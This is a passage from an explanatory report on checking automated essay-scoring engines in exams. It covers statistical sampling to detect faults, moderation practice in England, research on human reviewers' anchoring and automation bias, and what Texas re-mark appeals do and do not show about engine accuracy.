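Suppose a fault as large as the one in Massachusetts produces 1,400 wrong scores among 750,000 essays, and people mark a random 10% of the essays. The sample of 75,000 will contain about 140 wrongly scored essays, so people will almost certainly read some. But if large disagreements normally occur on 7% of essays, the sample will contain about 5,250 of them even without the fault. That number varies by chance, with a standard error of √(75,000 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 70.

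About ten of the 140 faulty essays would have produced a large disagreement even without the fault, so the fault adds roughly 130 large disagreements, which is just under two standard errors. An authority that investigated any rise of more than two standard errors would catch this fault a little less than half the time. If it waited for a rise of more than three standard errors, to avoid false alarms, it would catch the fault about 13% of the time.

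Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the authority knows the normal rate exactly. The fault raises the rate from 7.0% to less than 7.2%. Rates in Texas differed by several percentage points between grades, so the authority could easily attribute such a small rise to a slightly harder question.

### Dividing the sample

The same 140 essays can be obvious if the authority divides the sample results by hour, batch, question or group of candidates. Software faults often begin at a particular moment or affect a particular question, and when a fault is concentrated in one of these subsets, fewer ordinary disagreements obscure it.

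| Where the 1,400 faulty essays are | Sampled essays in the affected part | Large disagreements normally expected | Extra ones from the fault | Size of the rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, results not divided | 75,000 | 5,250 | 130 | 1.9 |
| All on one of 10 questions | 7,500 | 525 | 130 | 5.9 |
| All in one of 100 batches | 750 | 52 or 53 | 130 | 19 |
| Spread evenly over 100 batches | 750 in each | 52 or 53 in each | 1 or 2 in each | 0.2 |

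Dividing the results requires no extra human marking, but it reveals a fault only if the fault is concentrated in some of the groups. Dividing by batch cannot reveal the fault in the last row. That fault might be concentrated in another group, such as essays that begin with a quotation, but nobody will see this unless they sort the essays by how they begin.

Authorities can also monitor the engine's own marks, which exist for every answer. Suppose a batch of 7,500 essays normally contains about 750 zeros, and a fault gives 1,400 of the essays a zero. The total rises to about 2,000, so a simple count reveals the problem before a human marks any essays. A count will not reveal a fault that leaves the distribution of marks unchanged, such as one that swaps candidates' marks, so it cannot replace human marking.

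In spring 2024, Texas produced four reports a day. One showed how many answers to each question went to people and why. The others compared the engine's scores with people's on the random sample, on each type of routed answer, and on low-confidence answers alone. Reports like these are most sensitive to faults when each day's results are kept separate, because in a running total, nine normal days would dilute a fault that began on the tenth.

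Human marks also have to arrive in time. When Cambium retrained its engine, most of the human marks for Texas's essays had not yet arrived. A fault in one batch may be obvious in the final data but go unnoticed while there is still time to stop the marking.

### Sampling small groups on purpose

A simple random sample contains few answers from a small group. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 candidates have recently arrived in the country. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them. If the rate of large disagreement is 7%, the standard error for that group is nearly six percentage points, which makes the estimate too imprecise to be useful.

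Stratified sampling gives more precise estimates for small groups by setting a number for each group and choosing at random within it. The authority might take 300 recent arrivals and 700 other candidates, which cuts the standard error for recent arrivals to about 1.5 points. To get an overall figure, it must then weight each group's result by that group's share of all candidates. If the rate is 15% for recent arrivals and 7% for everyone else, the unweighted sample gives 9.4%, but the correct figure is 0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 7%, or about 7.2%.

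This makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, with a standard error of about 0.9 points instead of 0.8. The authority also has to know in advance which groups matter and have reliable records of who belongs to them.

An authority can also group answers by the engine's output. It might check more of the highest marks, or more of the answers the engine marked with low confidence, and still get a fair overall estimate by weighting the results. But every answer must have some known chance of selection. New Zealand's checks in 2026 did not meet this condition because they left out ordinary scripts far from the pass boundary.

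### Control charts

Among 100 batches, some will give odd results by chance. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps identify which ones deserve attention. It plots the rate for each batch in order, with limits usually set three standard errors above and below the normal rate. For samples of 750 essays and a normal rate of 7%, the limits are about 4.2% and 9.8%.

A batch above the upper limit calls for an investigation. A batch below the lower limit is also worth checking, because unusually close agreement might mean that markers have started to see the engine's marks. If nothing is wrong, about one batch in 500 will exceed the upper limit. Setting that limit at two standard errors would catch smaller faults but give two or three false alarms in every 100 batches.

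Control charts are good at detecting sudden, large changes but slow to detect small ones. If the disagreement rate rises from 7% to 8% and stays there, it will take more than 25 batches, on average, for one to cross the upper limit. A cumulative chart adds up the extra disagreements across batches. Here there are seven or eight per batch, so after 20 batches the total excess is about 150, compared with a standard error of about 31.

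The main difficulty is maintaining a steady supply of prompt human marks. A chart also needs a stable normal rate, which may shift if one morning's essays are harder to mark than another's. Separate charts for each question help, but the authority then has to collect enough human marks for each one.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

In acceptance sampling, another method from industry, an inspector tests a fixed number of items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are faulty. In marking, the rule might be to have people mark 200 essays from each batch and release the engine's marks if there are no more than 20 large disagreements. Otherwise, people would re-mark the whole batch.

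| True rate of large disagreement in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 7% | 96% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 15% | 3% |

This rule reliably separates normal batches from very bad ones, but it has only about an even chance of flagging a batch at 10%. A larger sample would be more reliable.

False alarms may require more reading than the sampling does. With 100 batches of 7,500 essays each, people read 20,000 essays for the samples. If every batch is normal, about four will still fail by chance, and people will re-mark some 30,000 essays unnecessarily. The obvious remedy is to sample perhaps 1,000 more essays from any batch that fails before deciding whether to re-mark the whole batch. Exam boards already use staged checks like this for work marked by teachers.

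### How England moderates coursework

In England, exam boards can already use a small sample to change the marks of candidates whose work nobody outside the school has seen. Teachers mark coursework and other non-exam tasks, and the boards then moderate each school's marking. Ofqual's *Marking and moderation (Conditions TQ9 to TQ10)* explains that boards must moderate before they issue results and change a school's marks where necessary.

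The sample size depends on how many candidates a school enters. Cambridge OCR's *Moderation and regression* (2026), a guide from one of the boards, gives the rules that the boards share:

| Candidates at the school | Pieces of work in the sample |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 | All |
| 16–100 | 15 |
| 101–200 | 20 |
| More than 200 | 25 |

A school with 60 candidates sends a sample of 15 pieces of work that covers the range of attainment. If five of the 60 pieces were badly mismarked, a purely random sample of 15 would miss all five about 22% of the time. However, the moderator starts with only part of the sample and looks at more only if some of those marks are out of line. If the moderator started with six randomly chosen pieces, the chance of missing all five would rise to 58%.

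The samples are small because their main purpose is to measure the school's general standard. If the gaps between a teacher's marks and the moderator's have a standard deviation of three marks, the average gap across 15 pieces has a standard error of 3 ÷ √15, or about 0.8 marks. That is precise enough to identify a school whose marks are five too high on average.

Exam boards set a tolerance for each task to allow for what AQA's guide *Moderation* describes as legitimate variation in judgement. If the moderator's marks for the sample are within that tolerance of the school's marks, the school's marks stand for all its students.

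If they are not, the board looks at more work and uses regression to find the line that best relates the teacher's marks to the moderator's. OxfordAQA (2025) describes the same method for its international exams. In an invented example, the line might be:

final mark = 2 + 0.8 × teacher's mark

A teacher's mark of 50 drops to 42, and a mark of 20 drops to 18. The board may apply the line to all the school's candidates or only to the part of the mark range where the problem lies. Being in the sample makes little difference, because Cambridge OCR adjusts marks to the overall trend. If the moderator gave 45 to a piece that the teacher had marked at 50, the candidate would normally still get 42. Cambridge OCR gives the moderator's mark to an extreme outlier, or in rare cases two, and to all candidates if the moderator has seen everyone's work.

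A line works only if the teacher has put the candidates in roughly the right order. Under JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)*, the exam boards' joint rules, a board may ask the school to reconsider its marks if the moderator seriously disagrees with the order. The board may instead apply the moderator's marks to every candidate, sometimes at a charge. Schools must keep all the marked work, including work outside the sample, so a full re-mark remains possible.

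The boards do not rely on chance where they know of a particular risk. If a teacher has to assess a relative or close friend, the school must send that candidate's work to the moderator even if it is not in the sample. The International Baccalaureate, which runs school qualifications in many countries, also departs from random selection. Its *Assessment principles and practices* (2020) says that it tends not to sample work with full marks, so that strong candidates have a chance of moving up.

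An exam authority could treat a scoring engine as one very large school. With 1,000 random answers to each question, it could measure the engine's general severity far more precisely than a moderator can measure a teacher's. If the engine gave everyone two marks too many, the authority could subtract two from every mark without re-marking any answers. But no adjustment based only on the marks can correct an engine that sometimes gives high marks to off-topic essays, because the marks do not show which essays those are.

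Coursework moderation has the same weakness. It can correct a school's general standard but still leave one candidate's mark badly wrong. JCQ does not allow a review of moderation for an individual candidate, or for a school whose marks the board left unchanged.

### Should one bad mark trigger a full re-mark?

Williamson leaves open whether one unexplained bad mark should lead people to re-mark the whole exam. The argument for re-marking is that if nobody knows why an engine gave zero to a good essay, they can't tell which other essays the same fault may have affected.

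As a fixed rule, though, it would amount to a ban on automated marking in large exams. Suppose the engine makes one inexplicable error in every 10,000 essays. A random sample of 75,000 would contain seven or eight of them, so a full re-mark would be almost certain every year. At 15 essays an hour, re-marking all 750,000 would take 50,000 hours. The human markers would also make mistakes, quite possibly at a higher rate than one in 10,000.

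Finding one bad mark suggests far more bad marks in the whole exam if the sample is small. If people find one in a random 75,000 of 750,000 essays, there are probably about nine more among the rest, and unlikely to be more than about 43. If they find one in a random 300, the best estimate for the whole exam is 2,500, and the true number could be nearly 12,000. An authority can reasonably investigate before it acts if its sample is large, but needs to check many more essays straight away if it is small.

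Staff could begin the investigation by running the same essay through the engine again. If the mark changes when the engine should always mark the same answer identically, the cause may be a damaged file or a change of version. Staff can then search all the answers for others with the same batch, question, length or wording as the wrongly marked one. If they find the cause, people can re-mark just the affected answers. Williamson also raises the possibility of using another AI for this. A second engine could help find suspect answers, but it may share the first one's errors, so people should decide the marks.

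Information from outside the engine can reveal errors on which the engine was confident. A longer guide with the same title, the International Baccalaureate's *Assessment principles and practices*, describes "at risk" re-marking, in which examiners check the work of students whose final grades are unexpectedly low. The 2020 guide says the comparison is with students' predicted grades. Some of the re-marking focuses on examiners whose marking already looks doubtful. An authority could similarly look for candidates whose essay mark is far below their teacher's prediction or their multiple-choice score, though this would not find marks that are too high.

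### When to stop

An authority needs to decide before marking begins what it will do when a sample fails. If it waits until results day is close, it will be tempted to treat any bad mark as an isolated case. Each of the possible rules has a drawback:

| Rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Re-mark everything after one unexplained serious error | In a large sample, the rule will almost always apply |
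| Re-mark everything if the error rate passes a limit | Rare but serious errors stand |
| Re-mark the batch, question or group where the error appeared | The fault may extend beyond it |
| Check more answers, then decide | It takes time and needs markers in reserve |

The most practical approach is probably to combine two rules. The authority would set a limit on the rate of ordinary disagreement for each question and pause the engine if the rate exceeded it. If people found a serious, unexplained error, they would check 300 more answers from the same batch and 300 from each neighbouring batch. They would re-mark any batch in which they found another error of the same kind, then check the batches next to it, until they found no more.

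If people find no errors in a random sample of 300 essays, the rule of three implies that the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 75 essays in a batch of 7,500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, they would have to read about a third of the batch and find no errors. The authority therefore has to say how many undetected errors it will accept, and hold back the results of any batch that has not been shown to meet that limit.

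## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Checking a random sample reveals only the faults that reviewers notice. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many wrong judgements, especially when they see the machine's verdict before forming their own.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have already seen. An examiner who would have given an essay 14 may give it 16 after seeing that a colleague gave it 18. In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, Murphy (1979) had two senior examiners re-mark 200 scripts, half of them with the first examiner's marks and comments removed. According to Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), the new marks differed from the old ones by an average of 2.7 marks when the examiners could see the old marks and 5.5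 when they could not.

Vidal Rodeiro found the same pattern in GCSE English and Classical Greek, where the two examiners' marks differed by an average of about 2 marks under blind marking and 0.7 under visible marking. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* offers two explanations: the second examiner may have drifted towards the first one's marks, or may have learned something useful from the first one's notes. Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict closer agreement.

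Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Unlike anchoring, it depends on where the mark came from. A reviewer with automation bias would question a mark from a colleague but accept the same mark from a marking engine. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

### Teachers shown a wrong mark

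The most direct test of whether teachers correct a machine's marks is *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, and others saw one, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the rest that an AI system had.

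| Fair mark | Average distance from it when a "colleague" gave the 5 | Average distance when an "AI" gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 is too harsh) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 (the 5 is too generous) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The given mark was three marks from the fair one, so teachers on average removed about half the error or less, on a task that required little more than counting. After allowing for the teachers' subjects, locations and other characteristics, the researchers estimate that labelling a harsh mark as the AI's led teachers to leave it 0.3 marks further from the fair one, an increase of 22%. The label made no clear difference to generous marks. But teachers left generous marks further from the fair mark than harsh ones, whoever had supposedly given them.

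The effect of the label was small compared with the error that remained under either label. Much of that error may be due to anchoring, but every teacher in the experiment saw a mark, so the experiment cannot show how much. The design of another trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, includes a group of teachers who see no mark.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. This is uncertain, because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases and gave these ratings after choosing their marks. The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were younger, more highly educated or more confident with technology, though the differences between groups are imprecisely estimated. An exam authority should not assume that people who are enthusiastic about AI will be the best at checking it.

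Real reviewers have more at stake than these teachers, whose only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. They also have a harder task, since nobody gives them a list of what is right and wrong in an essay.

### How many errors people catch

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured how often people catch a machine's errors when it gives reasons. Their 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether short messages from tutors praised students effectively. The task is simpler than marking an essay, but it also involves applying written criteria to a text. In each condition, participants judged 20 messages, and the AI was wrong about four. The table averages the results for tutors and other participants.

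| What participants saw | All judgements correct | Correct where the AI was wrong | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71% | 47% | 7 seconds |
| AI's verdict | 72% | 29% | 6 seconds |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 73% | 28% | 12 seconds |
| Verdict and written reasons | 74% | 23% | 11 seconds |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasons | 75% | 22% | 12 seconds |

The AI made participants slightly more accurate overall because it was right 80% of the time. But it also led them into errors they would otherwise have avoided. When the AI gave written reasons, participants caught fewer than a quarter of its errors, although they got almost half of the same kind of item right when working alone. Reading the reasons also made them spend longer on each judgement than they did without help.

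The trained tutors resisted wrong advice more often than the other participants, but they also rejected more good advice and were less accurate overall. None of the groups using AI was as accurate as the AI alone. For an exam authority, however, a reviewer's overall accuracy matters less than their accuracy on the answers the engine got wrong, since those are the ones that need a reviewer.

These results also show that an agreement rate can be misleading. Based on the published averages, participants agreed with the AI on about 72% of items when working alone and about 85% when they could see its verdict and written reasons. Agreement rose by 13 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only three.

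### When assistance improves marking

Machine suggestions can help weak markers. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked ten student teachers and five experienced teachers in China to mark 50 English essays. The markers then saw an engine's marks, confidence values and explanations, and could change their own marks. The researchers compared the results with the marks the essays had received in school exams.

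| Marker | QWK before seeing the engine's marks | QWK after |
|---|---|---|
| Student teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Engine alone | 0.73 | – |

The student teachers improved considerably, but still did worse than the engine alone. The experienced teachers did better than the engine once they had seen its marks, though their improvement was small and could be due to chance. No group looked at the essays a second time without the engine's help, so some of the gain may come from the second look. The engine was also trained on marks from the same school exams, so teachers who moved towards its marks would tend to agree more with the official ones.

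The experienced teachers reported that the engine made them more efficient. But they had to mark every essay before seeing the engine's mark, so the experiment does not show that an authority would save time by using the same procedure.

An engine can also help without suggesting a mark. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested FeedbackWriter with 11 teaching assistants on a US economics course. For each point in the mark scheme, the system highlighted the relevant sentences in a student's essay, assessed whether the student had covered the point, and drafted a comment. The designers left the boxes for scores and final comments empty so that the teaching assistants had to fill them in themselves.

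Students who received feedback written with the system's help produced revised essays that were half a standard deviation better, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. They did no better on a later test of what they had learned. The assistants said that the system helped them find errors they had overlooked and that its own mistakes were easy to correct. However, Lu and colleagues studied feedback, which can be helpful without being as exact as an exam mark has to be.

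None of these experiments compares assisted marking with dividing the answers between people and the engine, each marking alone. The nearest evidence comes from radiology, where Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although the two overlapped. The researchers concluded that it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI alone than to a person assisted by AI. Marking differs from radiology in many ways, but this finding gives some support to sending hard answers to people who mark them from scratch.

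### What agreement proves

An exam authority can show reviewers the engine's mark, have them mark without seeing it, or have a person and the engine mark in parallel and ask another person to settle the differences. The same rate of agreement between human and engine means something different in each case.

**Visible review.** Suppose that blind markers would agree exactly with an engine on 6,000 of 10,000 essays, differ by one mark on 3,500 and differ by more on 500. Reviewers who see the engine's marks may reasonably let the one-mark differences stand and correct only the larger ones. Their agreement rate will then be 95%, compared with 60% for the blind markers, although the engine is the same. If they overlook half of the larger differences, the rate rises to 97.5%, so worse reviewing makes the engine look better. High agreement shows only that reviewers did not object, and they may not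 have read the essays carefully. A correction is more informative to the authority, because the reviewer made it despite the influence of seeing the engine's mark.

In blind marking, the human marker does not see the engine's mark. Agreement then means that the two reached the same mark independently, so the authority can fairly compare the agreement rate with the rate between two people. Texas's human markers work blind, which makes its published figures useful. Agreement does not prove that the mark is right, since both may have made the same error.

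Blind marking is less clearly the best way to decide a candidate's final mark. In Ofqual's 2015 study, 32 senior examiners re-marked scripts from three exams in different ways. Ofqual estimated each script's true mark by averaging several independent blind marks. The original marks were within two marks of this estimate on 74% of scripts. The figure rose to 86% when two examiners marked blind and then discussed their differences. It was about five or six percentage points lower when examiners reviewed the original marking, and a single blind re-mark did worse than such a review.

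This result is stronger than it looks, because the researchers estimated the true mark by averaging the single blind marks, which should have favoured those marks. A lone blind marker avoids the first examiner's errors but adds new ones, and cannot use the first examiner's notes. Ofqual's finding may not apply to a marking engine, which may leave no notes or leave notes that do not explain its mark.

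In **parallel marking with a third person**, the initial agreement rate between the first person and the engine means the same as in blind marking if neither has access to the other's marks. When they disagree, the third person's decision is evidence of which was right, as long as the authority conceals which mark came from the engine. Agreement after that decision is not evidence about the engine, because the procedure is designed to produce a single mark.

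Teachers sometimes prefer the machine's mark when they don't know which mark it is. In *Human or AI?* (2025), they chose among three anonymous marks for each of ten pieces of student design work. The teaching assistant's mark was the most popular for six pieces and the AI's for four. The third mark, a hybrid of the two, was never the most popular, which is slight evidence against assuming that a compromise is fairest. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) similarly treats the AI as a parallel marker whose disagreements with human markers can reveal inconsistencies in their marking.

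The examiners in Ofqual's study usually found it fairly easy to agree, but settling their disagreements took from half an hour to more than an hour for each pack of ten scripts. That is at least three minutes per script for each examiner, on top of the marking.

An authority can combine blind and visible review by having reviewers record their own mark before they see the engine's. It would calculate agreement from that first mark and let reviewers change it afterwards, as Xiao and colleagues did. This method would suit New Zealand, where the engine's evaluators have suggested that markers review the engine's marks near the pass boundary instead of marking blind. It would keep the independent comparison but save markers little time.

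### Time and pay

Reviewers save time mainly by reading essays less thoroughly, which makes their review less useful. Suppose an essay takes four minutes to mark, three for reading and one for choosing the mark. A reviewer who reads the whole essay and then accepts the engine's mark saves at most one minute, or 25%. To save more than that, the reviewer has to skim the essay.

British universities and colleges encountered this problem in a trial of AI marking and feedback tools run by Jisc, which provides technology services to them. Thirty-eight took part, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. Jisc's *The practicalities of keeping the human in the loop* (2026) explains that educators were using AI to reduce their workload, so they expected to trust it to some extent. They saw little point in using it if they had to study both the student's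 work and the AI's output closely. The danger is that educators will only glance at the work and click "next", as reported in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026).

Jisc recommends that educators read the work and make notes before they see the AI's feedback. They can then concentrate on the work's overall quality while the AI checks it against the criteria and writes detailed comments. Tom Moule of Jisc told Times Higher Education that this may produce richer feedback for the same effort rather than save time. That could be worthwhile on a university course, but an exam authority that needs only a mark gains little from it.

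Paying reviewers per essay could make the problem worse. At £1 per essay, a reviewer who marks 15 an hour makes £15, but could make £60 by glancing at each essay for a minute and accepting the engine's mark. None of the experiments above varied the rate or method of payment, so the size of this effect is unknown. Hourly pay would remove the incentive to rush, though reviewers would still be under pressure from deadlines.

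Authorities could check whether reviewers are rushing by adapting the seeds that England's boards use. They could put answers with deliberately wrong engine marks into each reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer corrects. Some of the wrong marks should be too generous, since the Greek teachers left those furthest from the fair mark. These seeds would show how far to trust the other results of visible review. The authority would have to restore the right marks before issuing results.

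### Authority to change a mark

Reviewers' corrections also depend on what they think their job is. Of the 31 examiners who answered Ofqual's questionnaire in 2015, 17 agreed that they were mainly looking to confirm the original mark. Twelve agreed that a review was basically a re-mark, and twelve disagreed. A script's chance of getting a new mark could therefore depend on which examiner received it.

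English boards have had to tell reviewers since 2016 to change a mark only for a clear marking error, according to OCR's *"New era in fairness" for marking reviews* (2016). If an authority applied the same rule to reviews of an engine's marks, reviewers would leave every mark that an examiner could conceivably justify. A low correction rate would then partly reflect the rule, so it could not be used as evidence that the engine was accurate.

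Reviewers may also hesitate to take marks away from real candidates. On one paper in Ofqual's study, examiners lowered 38% of marks when they knew the candidates would not be affected, compared with 23% in the earlier, real reviews of the same scripts. Ofqual could only guess at the reason, and examiners may have become stricter in the months between. But if reluctance played a part, reviewers would correct an engine that marks too harshly more readily than one that marks too generously.

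### Reasons that do not explain the mark

A written explanation should help a reviewer find mistakes, but only if it describes how the engine reached its mark. In the engine that Xiao and colleagues tested, a fast component usually produced the mark, while a separate, slower language model wrote the explanation. The teachers still rated the explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness.

Such an explanation can be useful if it points to real strengths and weaknesses in the essay. It becomes dangerous when the fast component has made a mistake, because it may then give plausible reasons for a wrong mark. Williamson warns that saliency analysis, a technical method that estimates how much each part of a text influenced the engine's result, can also mislead.

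Explanations are safer when they cite evidence that the reviewer can check. For example, a reviewer can confirm or reject "The candidate misreads the second source in paragraph three" by looking at the answer, but "The argument is generally well developed" gives them nothing to check. Even good evidence does not show what the engine has left out, so the reviewer still has to read the whole answer.

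### Losing the skill to check

People learn to mark by marking, and authorities choose senior examiners from those who have done it for years. The decline in expertise that Williamson fears may therefore not appear until the present examiners retire. People who still mark may also see only borderline, very short or unusual answers, which would give them little chance to maintain a sense of what an ordinary good answer looks like.

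Teachers would also lose some of what they learn from marking. Bauckham (2026), the head of the English regulator, notes in *Ofqual boss* that teachers who hand their marking to AI are one step removed from the understanding that comes from reading students' work. Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology, sees a similar risk to the craft of giving feedback in universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI*. Both warnings are informed, but neither includes a measurement of how much skill people lose.

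Better engines may not reduce the need for expertise, because people who can mark well only with an engine's help are poorly placed to notice when it is wrong. The student teachers in Xiao and colleagues' experiment came close to the experienced teachers once they had help, but the researchers did not test whether the student teachers marked any better when the help was gone.

The simplest protection is to have every reviewer regularly blind-mark some ordinary answers chosen at random. An authority that checks a random sample already needs people to do this. Sharing the work among all the reviewers, rather than leaving it to a small specialist team, would maintain more people's skills at little extra cost.

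### Is it fair to mark some candidates by machine?

Williamson treats fairness as applying the same criteria consistently, whoever the marker and candidate are. Under partial review, some candidates get their final mark from a trained examiner and others from an engine, and the two may respond to different things in an answer. Bauckham adds that students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work using expert judgement.

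Candidates already get different markers, some harsher than others. An engine might reduce this inequality by marking most answers to the same standard. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* argues that human marking can also vary with tiredness and personal impressions of a student, whereas a model can mark without knowing who wrote the answer. The researchers did not test whether the model was fairer in these respects.

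This reply works best when candidates are assigned to human markers at random, because they all then have the same chance of meeting a harsh or generous one. It works less well when assignment depends on the engine's confidence, which varies with how the candidate writes. Suppose two essays both deserve 18 out of 20, but the engine pulls high marks towards the middle and gives each of them 16. The system sends one to an examiner because its structure is unusual, and the examiner gives it 18, while the other keeps its 16 because its structure is conventional. If particular groups of candidates tend to write in one of these ways, the routing rule will systematically help or harm them.

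An authority can test for this by having people blind-mark a random sample from each group and at each level of attainment. If their marks differ consistently from the engine's, it can adjust the engine's marks or have people mark the affected range. Bauckham's point about expectations is harder to answer with statistics. Candidates who believe that an examiner will read their work have a reasonable complaint if nobody does, even if the mark is right. An authority should at least tell them in advance how it will mark their answers.

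## What appeals and re-marks show

If only an engine has marked an answer, the candidate can often ask for a person to re-mark it. Texas schools asked for 64,489 re-marks of reading tests in spring 2026, and more than 13,300 scores went up. The share of scores that rise is a poor measure of how often the engine is wrong, because districts choose which tests to send and Texas does not lower scores after a re-mark. Some district leaders still cite results like these as evidence that the engine marks badly.

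### How a re-mark works

In Texas, parents and district leaders can dispute a mark through the district. The testing coordinator submits the request online with a purchase order number, according to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*. A person then re-marks the student's written answers, and the district pays $50 if the score does not rise.

The deadline for requesting a re-mark depends on what the district wants to change. After each round of tests, districts have a short period to check their data. The Texas Education Agency told them that this period ran from 15 to 29 January for the December 2025 tests. If a district requests a re-mark within that period and the mark rises, the new mark counts towards the ratings of the school and the district. ESC Region 13 says a later request comes too late for the ratings but can still help the student, for instance by turning a fail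 in English I into a pass.

In England, a school or college applies to the exam board for a review of marking, usually by late September for the summer exams. The boards run a faster service for students whose university place depends on the result. Students must consent, because the review can lower their mark and their grade. A different examiner reviews the script and corrects only marking errors. The boards charge a fee, which they normally refund if the grade changes.

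### Dallas and the rest of Texas

Dallas Independent School District has asked for thousands of re-marks a year. In 2025 it submitted 5,420 tests, and scores rose on 35% of them, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises Menchaca's reporting, gives the district's 2026 figure.

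| Year | District or state | Sent for re-marking | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Dallas | Over 4,600 answers | About 43% |
| 2025 | Dallas | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| 2026 | Dallas | Over 5,100 tests | 34% |
| 2025 | All of Texas, by late July | About 21,600 tests | 28% |
| 2026 | All of Texas | 64,489 tests | About 21% |

No row shows any scores falling, because the rules don't allow a re-mark to lower a score. The 65% of Dallas tests whose scores stayed the same in 2025 therefore include any that the second marker thought had been marked too generously. The 2024 Dallas figure counts answers, and a test can contain several, which is presumably why it exceeds the 2,758 requests that Menchaca gives for the whole state that spring.

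Between 2025 and 2026 the number of requests tripled but the number of raised scores only doubled. If the first 21,600 requests in 2026 succeeded as often as those in 2025, only about 17% of the other 43,000 or so succeeded. A lower rate would be expected if districts send their most promising cases first. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to news coverage and to superintendents talking to each other, both of which could increase requests even if the marking had not become worse.

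### Why the success rate is not an error rate

Case A of the 100-answer example in the first section shows how re-marking only low marks can mislead. The human and the engine gave the same average mark, but the human gave one mark to 5 of the 30 answers that the engine had marked zero. Re-marking those 30 would raise 5 of them (17%) and could not lower any, because there is no mark below zero. A district that sent only those answers would conclude that the engine was harsh. If it sent only the 30 answers with full marks, 5 would fall, none would rise, and the engine would look generous. Re-marking all 100 would raise 10 marks and lower 10. Under the Texas rule only the 10 increases would stand, so the average would rise by a tenth of a mark even though the engine had not been harsh on average.

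Real essays leave more room for disagreement. In the random sample from spring 2024, the engine's total for ideas differed from the human total on 41% to 51% of essays, depending on the grade, though the averages were almost the same. If the human total was higher about as often as it was lower, people would have raised the ideas mark on roughly 20% to 25% of essays picked at random. Differences over conventions and short answers would probably add to that.

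So the statewide success rates of 28% and 21% are about what random re-marking would produce if marks could only go up, and they could arise without a faulty engine. If anything, it is surprising that districts did not do better by choosing what to have re-marked. One possible reason is anchoring. If re-markers can see the first mark, they will probably change fewer marks than if it were hidden.

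Dallas's 35% is higher, but that could be because teachers chose well which essays to send for re-marking. Suppose a second marker would raise the marks of 250 out of 1,000 essays. Teachers who know the students read the essays and send 200, including 70 of those 250. Marks would then rise for 35% of the essays sent, compared with 25% of all the essays. Teachers would only have to be slightly better than chance at spotting low marks to produce this difference.

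Dallas had its best results on appeal, 43%, in 2024. Yet in that spring's random sample, the engine was hardly any harsher than people on average. Both can be true, because the district chose which answers to appeal rather than picking them at random. The random sample also seems to exclude automatic zeros, so a district that appealed mainly against those could have found real errors that weren't in the sample.

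Bot Mutiny reports that nearly 90% of the districts that asked for re-marks in 2026 had at least one score go up. That figure is easy to misread. If each test has a 21% chance of rising, a district that sends only ten tests has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.79¹⁰) of seeing at least one rise, and the average district sent about 250.

Under 0.5% of all written reading answers changed, according to San Angelo LIVE!, but this figure may make the marking look better than it is, because districts sent only about 2% of the tests for re-marking. Nobody re-marked the rest on request, so 0.5% cannot be the engine's error rate either. By the estimate from the 2024 data, about 150,000 unchecked essays had an ideas mark at least two points away from the one people would have given. If half of those marks were too low, 75,000 essays were under-marked, several times the number of scores that appeals raised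 in 2026.

### The third-grade results

One result from 2025 is too large to explain in this way. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for re-marking, and 85% of them rose. Nearly 40% rose by four or more marks on a ten-mark scale. According to the News-Journal, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts sent across Texas went up, compared with 28% for all grades. Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, asked what had happened in third grade.

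Teachers are unlikely to be so much better at spotting undermarked essays by eight-year-olds than by teenagers. The engine also had no known weakness in third grade, where large differences between its marks and human marks were rarer than in most other grades in the 2024 random sample.

A fault in the retrained engine is one possible cause. Another is the rules for automatic zeros, which gave zero to almost 16% of third-grade essays in 2024. An essay wrongly given zero by a rule could easily gain four marks or more when a person reads it. The re-markers may also have marked more generously than the first markers. The agency could largely separate these explanations by sorting the re-marks by first mark and first marker, which needs no new marking.

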